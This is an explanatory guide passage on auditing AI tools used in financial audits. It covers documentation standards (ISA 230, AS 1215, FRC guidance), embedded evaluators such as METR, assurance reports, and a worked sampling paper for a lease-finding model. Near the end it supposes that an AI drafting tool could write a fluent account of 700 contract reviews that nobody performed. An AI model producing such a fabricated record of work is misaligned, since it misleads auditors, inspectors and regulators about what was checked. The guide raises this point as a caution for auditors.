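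Proof of faithful execution doesn't show that an answer is correct. IMMACULATE could prove that the promised model marked the haulage agreement "no", and FlashProve could prove it for that exact reply. The answer would still be wrong if the master agreement never reached the model, or if the model misread it. The proof does, however, link a test to later use. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proving which version is running would let an auditor check whether outsiders evaluated that version. If the company measured an error rate of 0.9% in March, proof that the same model ran in May removes one reason to doubt that the figure still applies, though the instructions, documents and search could have changed.

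### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

A few evaluators get far more access than any customer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also assess the company. Anthropic argues that outsiders have to examine some of the evidence about its models on the public's behalf, because that evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

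A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the arrangement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

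In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Readers of these assessments should therefore check what the assessors were allowed to examine and whether they objected to any redactions.

These arrangements cover model risks at a few developers, and an ordinary auditor cannot get the same access. The recent reviews that METR lists are about automated research, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. A company's auditor can read them to learn about known weaknesses, particularly if the company uses agents, but they do not report how often a system makes errors when finding leases.

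### Assurance reports from accountants

Accounting firms increasingly sell assurance reports on AI systems, and a supplier may offer a customer one of these reports instead of access to the system. For assurance on subjects other than financial accounts, many firms follow an international standard called ISAE 3000. It requires suitable criteria for judging the subject, and it allows either reasonable assurance or limited assurance, which involves less work.

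Because the criteria can differ so much, two reports with similar titles may have little in common. One might conclude that the supplier follows its own AI policy, and another that the lease finder missed no more than 2% of leases in a stated test. Only the second is direct evidence about the lease register, and only if the test contracts resemble the company's.

The auditor should also find out who chose the criteria, which version of the system the firm examined, and whether it tested outputs or only procedures. If the firm also helped design the system, it has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. The supplier usually pays for the report, as companies do for audits of their accounts, so the firm's independence rules and the detail of its tests matter more than its reputation.

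### What to do when a supplier refuses

When a supplier does not provide the evidence requested, the auditor should first find out why. If the supplier is worried about confidentiality, it may let the auditor inspect records on its premises or accept a specialist whom both sides trust. If it never kept the logs, the company can only negotiate better terms for next year.

If the supplier refuses to reveal when it updated the model, the auditor can compensate by testing more answers. A random sample of the year's stored answers can still be used to estimate the year's error rate, because it covers every version that produced them. For a 5% limit, the auditor needs 59 sampled answers with no errors. But a sample of that size could miss a bad version that ran only in June. To get the same assurance about each month separately, the auditor needs 59 error-free answers from each month, or 708 in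 total.

For future work, the company could narrow its use of the model, either by using it only to decide which contracts staff read first or by limiting it to standard office leases and having a person read everything else. It could also switch to a model with published weights and run it on its own machines. The auditor could then examine the version and settings directly, although the new model would need its own accuracy tests.

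Some questions can be answered only with evidence from the supplier. If a customer hires an auditor to report whether the supplier served the promised version all year, the auditor can't establish this by checking the system's answers about leases, even if they are all correct. Without the supplier's evidence, the auditor has to limit the conclusion or decline to give one. If the question is whether the lease liabilities are right, the auditor may be able to answer it by reading enough contracts, and the supplier's refusal to provide evidence need not affect the opinion on the accounts.

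## Documenting the work and wording the conclusion

After testing the answers and collecting what the supplier will provide, the auditor has to document the work and the conclusion for people who took no part in either, such as next year's audit team or a regulator's inspectors. The supplier may have retired the model by the time they open the file.

### The experienced-auditor test

ISA 230 is the international standard on audit documentation. According to the text in the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), the papers must enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand:

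- the nature, timing and extent of the procedures
- their results and the evidence obtained
- the significant matters that arose, the conclusions, and the significant judgements behind them.

A more recent Irish version, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), keeps this test. The American counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (amended version effective 15 December 2026), has nearly the same test but also requires that the reader be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Background notes to *AS 1215* trace the idea to a "standard of reviewability" that the US General Accounting Office used for government audits.

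Under both standards, this reader is an experienced auditor who understands audit work and the company's industry but need not know anything about AI. The audit team therefore has to explain terms such as "temperature" in the file wherever the conclusion depends on them.

The test requires that the reader can follow the auditor's judgement, not that the reader can run the system again and get the same output. Auditors have always documented procedures that nobody can repeat, such as watching a stock count. The auditor can record what they observed, who was responsible, and where and when the count took place. An inspector cannot watch last December's count, but can tell from this record whether the auditor went to the right warehouse on the right day. Similarly, an inspector can read the haulage agreement and the model's stored answer, follow the auditor's reasons for calling that answer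 wrong, and agree or disagree.

Some parts of the work, such as the sample selection and the arithmetic, should still repeat exactly. If an inspector recalculates the upper limit for the error rate and gets a different figure, somebody has made a mistake.

The file also has to explain the work in writing, because under both standards an auditor's oral explanation is not enough by itself. American auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. They may add to it later if they record who made the addition, when and why, but they may not delete anything. A company may delete its run logs well before the seven years are up, so the auditor should copy the run records of the sampled contracts into the audit file.

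The standards differ on contradictory evidence. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information about significant findings that contradicts their final conclusion. ISA 230 requires them to explain how they dealt with an inconsistency on a significant matter, but does not require them to keep incorrect or superseded papers. A second run on the same input does not supersede an unwelcome first run, because it does not correct an error in the first and both runs are evidence of how the system behaves.

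### The FRC's guidance on what to keep where

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), published in June of that year, applies the British version of this test to AI tools that audit teams use themselves. It would cover an audit firm's own lease finder. If the company runs the lease finder, the auditor documents the tests of it under the general rules. The guidance splits the records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit:

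| Subject | Firm's central files | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the tool does, why, and the type of technology | A brief description, and what the tool contributed to this audit |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless a central control blocks all but the latest approved one |
| Suitability | Criteria for when teams may use the tool | The team's assessment against those criteria, including how it made sure the input was complete and accurate |
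| Development and approval | Choice of model, source of test data, and the main steps in certification | Evidence of approval for this audit, unless the firm approved the tool for every audit |
| Use | Training and guidance, including on automation bias | The team's changes to the configuration, the data or prompts entered, and how the team used the outputs |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation it can keep centrally. When one team has adapted a tool for one client, more of the documentation needs to be on that client's file. If a supplier updates its tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure that the tool remains suitable, for instance by running the same test items every day.

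When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC leaves it to professional judgement whether to document every run or only the last. That choice should depend on why the team repeated the run. If the first run used the wrong folder, one line about the mistake and a record of the second run are enough. If the team reran the tool because the first answer looked odd, the file should include both answers, since the last one alone would hide the variation.

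The FRC expects less documentation when the team checks every output against the source it cites, because the sources then become the evidence and it matters less that an AI tool found them. Its example is a language model that researches the audited company's business environment. These checks do not cover omissions, so the file still needs separate evidence about the contracts marked "no".

Tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, may need no mention on the audit file unless an experienced auditor would need the information to understand the basis for the audit report.

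The most useful notes explain how the team interpreted the outputs. In the FRC's worked example, a tool flags some journals (entries in the accounting records) because their values are unusual for journals with that description. The team finds that the values are correct. It then suspects the unflagged journals with the same description, investigates them, and finds genuine transactions with wrong descriptions. The team documents why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent and why it believes the wrong descriptions are not more widespread, so a reader could challenge either conclusion without running the tool.

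The guidance adds no requirements, as the FRC (2025) stressed when announcing it. Inspectors still assess firms against the auditing and quality management standards.

### American rules in late 2026

The AICPA published a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, in October 2026. It has one section on AI in the audited company and another on AI in the audit firm, according to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026). Partners in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them, and ensure that staff use them appropriately. Bacudo reports that the AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, the guidance an auditor of the 12,000 contracts would need most.

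American auditors of private companies follow the AICPA's documentation standard, AU-C 230. The standard applies in full to procedures that use AI, according to *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, an article from California's society of accountants, CalCPA. The article warns that the working papers have to explain what the AI procedures were and how the auditor evaluated the outputs, not just state that the team used an AI tool.

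For audits of public companies, AS 1215 has no separate rules for AI. Its amended version takes effect on the same day as QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on how firms manage the quality of their audits (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

More specific rules could follow, but probably not soon. On 23 June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) asked the public for the first time what its standard-setting and research agendas should contain, and set a deadline of 7 August for comments. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time* reports that one possible project would consider changes related to data and technology, including AI. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended continuing research on data and technology but giving priority to projects on fraud, auditor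 independence and other subjects. An audit firm quoted in Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* wanted guidance first and possibly new standards later. Bramwell's *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the board updated its agendas around the start of October. Auditors of 2026 accounts will therefore have to apply the general test to AI themselves.

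### A working paper for the 12,000 contracts

Suppose an auditor of the company's accounts wants to know how many leases the company's lease finder missed. The auditor has already read the 300 largest contracts marked "no". A pilot showed that the system handles haulage badly, so the auditor has also read all 400 haulage contracts marked "no". None of them was among the 300 largest, which leaves 10,100 contracts. The working paper for these might look like this:

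| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how many leases the lease finder missed, as evidence on whether the lease liabilities are complete. |
| System and version | Lease finder 3.2 with instruction version 7 (copy attached). All 12,000 run records, from 1 March to 31 May 2026, contain the same model identifier. |
| Known causes of variation | Random choice of words, rounding on the supplier's servers, and a search that sometimes misses master agreements. With inputs frozen, 36 of 300 reference contracts got different answers within five runs. |
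| Reliance decision | Answers go straight into the lease register. The auditor can accept at most 100 missed leases here, or 0.99%, with no allowance for other checks. The partner approved this limit on 11 January, before testing began. |
| Population | 10,100 smaller contracts marked "no", excluding haulage. The auditor matched the run log to the contract list and to the supplier's usage report and found no gaps. |
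| Sample and seed | 700 contracts, with at most two errors allowed. The firm's sampling program (version 5.1) drew them at random with seed 48213 from the list sorted by contract number. List attached. |
| Grading method | One accountant read each contract and its amendments without seeing the model's answer, and applied the attached definition of a lease. A second accountant independently read 100 of the 700, chosen at random. They disagreed on three, which the audit manager read and settled. |
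| Errors | Two missed leases: forklifts in contract 4417 (£14,000) and warehouse space in contract 9082 (£23,000). |
| Follow-up | In 4417, the search missed an amendment. The auditor read the 38 other contracts with amendments in the same folder and found no more missed leases. In 9082, the model received the full text but misread the supplier's right to move the goods elsewhere. The company added both leases to the register. |
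| Conclusion | At 95% confidence, the lease finder missed leases in fewer than 0.9% of these 10,100 contracts, or fewer than 91. This is below the limit of 100. |
| Sign-off | Names of the preparer and reviewer, with the date each finished. |

The seed in this paper is for the sampling program, not the language model. An inspector who runs the same program with the same list and seed will draw the same 700 contracts. This shows that the auditor did not pick easy ones, provided the auditor did not try several seeds first. The auditor can rule that out by fixing the seed in the audit plan before the company hands over the list.

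The date of the reliance decision also matters, because an auditor who set the tolerable rate after testing the sample could have raised it if a third error had put the upper limit above 1%. The error rate excludes the 38 follow-up contracts because the auditor chose them because of a suspected fault.

The causes of variation do not affect the estimate of past errors, because the company used one stored answer for each contract. But they help the reader judge the follow-up, and would matter a great deal if the company planned to run the contracts again next year.

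A separate paper would cover the haulage contracts, where the auditor found 40 missed leases. The company can correct the register, but the lease finder still failed on 10% of those contracts, so the auditor has to assess the lease finder as a weak control even if the corrected liabilities are right. If the weakness is a significant deficiency, AS 1215 requires the auditor to include it in the engagement completion document, which lists all the audit's significant findings.

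### Wording that the evidence supports

A conclusion should state which outputs the auditor tested, for which kind of error, and over what period. "The model is accurate" leaves out all three and attributes the result to the model alone, although a different instruction or search could have changed the error rate.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| 59 random outputs with no errors | "At 95% confidence the error rate for these outputs in this period was below 5%" | "The model is accurate" |
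| 700 "no" answers with two errors | "At 95% confidence, the system missed leases in fewer than 91 of these 10,100 contracts" | "The lease register is complete" |
| Five runs on 300 reference contracts, with 36 changed answers | "The answer changed for 12% of the reference contracts within five runs" | "The system is 88% reliable" |
| An AI tool read 10,800 contracts and flagged 411, which staff then read | "Staff read every contract that the tool flagged" | "Staff checked all 10,800 contracts" |
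| A SOC 2 Type 2 report | "The supplier's controls over model changes worked from January to September" | "The supplier's answers are right" |

"At 95% confidence" means that the test would fail a system whose error rate is right at the 5% limit at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system's error rate is below 5%. That chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so a sample with no errors is more convincing for a system that did well last year than for one that failed its pilot.

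The sentence that states the result should also state the period and version it covers, because people often quote that sentence on its own. If the supplier had replaced the model on 15 April and the auditor had drawn one sample from all three months, the conclusion would apply to the three months together. To conclude that "version 2 missed fewer than 0.9%", the auditor would need a sample from version 2 alone. It would also be wrong to write "the system misses fewer than 0.9% of leases", because the present tense extends the result to runs after May and the percentage refers to contracts marked "no", not to leases.

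### When a limitation must reach the audit report

Auditors record most of these limits only in the working papers, because readers of an opinion on a company's accounts do not need details such as the version number of a lease-finding tool. The auditor has to change the report when they cannot get enough evidence and the possible effect on the accounts is material.

The auditor doesn't need to mention missing run logs in the opinion on the accounts if the lease liabilities can be tested directly. But suppose the company has lost 900 of the contracts, the suppliers won't send copies, and payment records suggest that these contracts could contain £6 million of leases, three times what the auditor can accept. If no other procedure can narrow the figure, the auditor has to modify the opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for the lease liabilities. If much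 of the accounts could be affected, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer.

ISA 230 and AS 1215 both require the auditor to document matters that could lead to a modified report. The file should therefore explain the missing contracts even if the auditor later finds enough evidence and does not modify the report.

The limits belong at the front of the report when the AI system is itself the subject of the audit. A customer who reads that a lease finder "met the criteria" will apply that result to its own contracts. The report should give the version, the test period, the kinds of contract tested, the definition of an error and the error rate. If the supplier refused to show which version ran, the report has to disclose that too, because the reader then cannot know whether the result applies to the system on sale.

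### Whether documentation displaces checking

Documenting a tool takes time that an auditor could spend reading contracts. The FRC accepts this objection and warns that over-documentation can divert time from work that would do more for audit quality. CalCPA's article reports that an unnamed PCAOB board member feared inspectors might demand that firms "turn over every rock" on AI models. Procedures that use AI could then take more work to defend than sampling by hand, and firms would have a reason to avoid them even where these procedures find more errors.

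The same article describes the opposite problem. It reports that PCAOB inspectors found firms using AI to spot unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated the tool, what data it used, or how they had evaluated false alarms. A reader would need that information to judge whether the unflagged entries were safe to leave alone. The article does not identify the inspection reports, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was.

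The best reply to the objection is that auditors should document more when they rely more on the model. Under AS 1215, the extent of documentation depends on the risk of misstatement, the judgement involved and the significance of the evidence, among other factors. A paragraph about the model is enough if lawyers read all 12,000 contracts and the model only sets the reading order, but the auditor needs the full working paper if nobody opens the contracts it marked "no".

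Even that paper takes little time compared with the checking. The auditor in the example read 1,400 contracts (the largest ones, the haulage contracts and the sample). At 20 minutes each, that is about 467 hours. If the working paper takes a day, it adds less than 2%. Demands for things like a full account of the model's architecture take much more work to meet, and the account would not help anyone decide whether contract 9082 contains a lease. Where such material is useful at all, the firm can write it once and keep it centrally.

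Language models also make long working papers easy to produce. The FRC's guidance mentions tools that draft working papers, and such a tool could produce a fluent description of 700 contract reviews that nobody carried out. AS 1215 requires the file to demonstrate that the work was performed. The accountants' notes on each contract, made before they saw the model's answer, are better evidence of this than any summary written afterwards.
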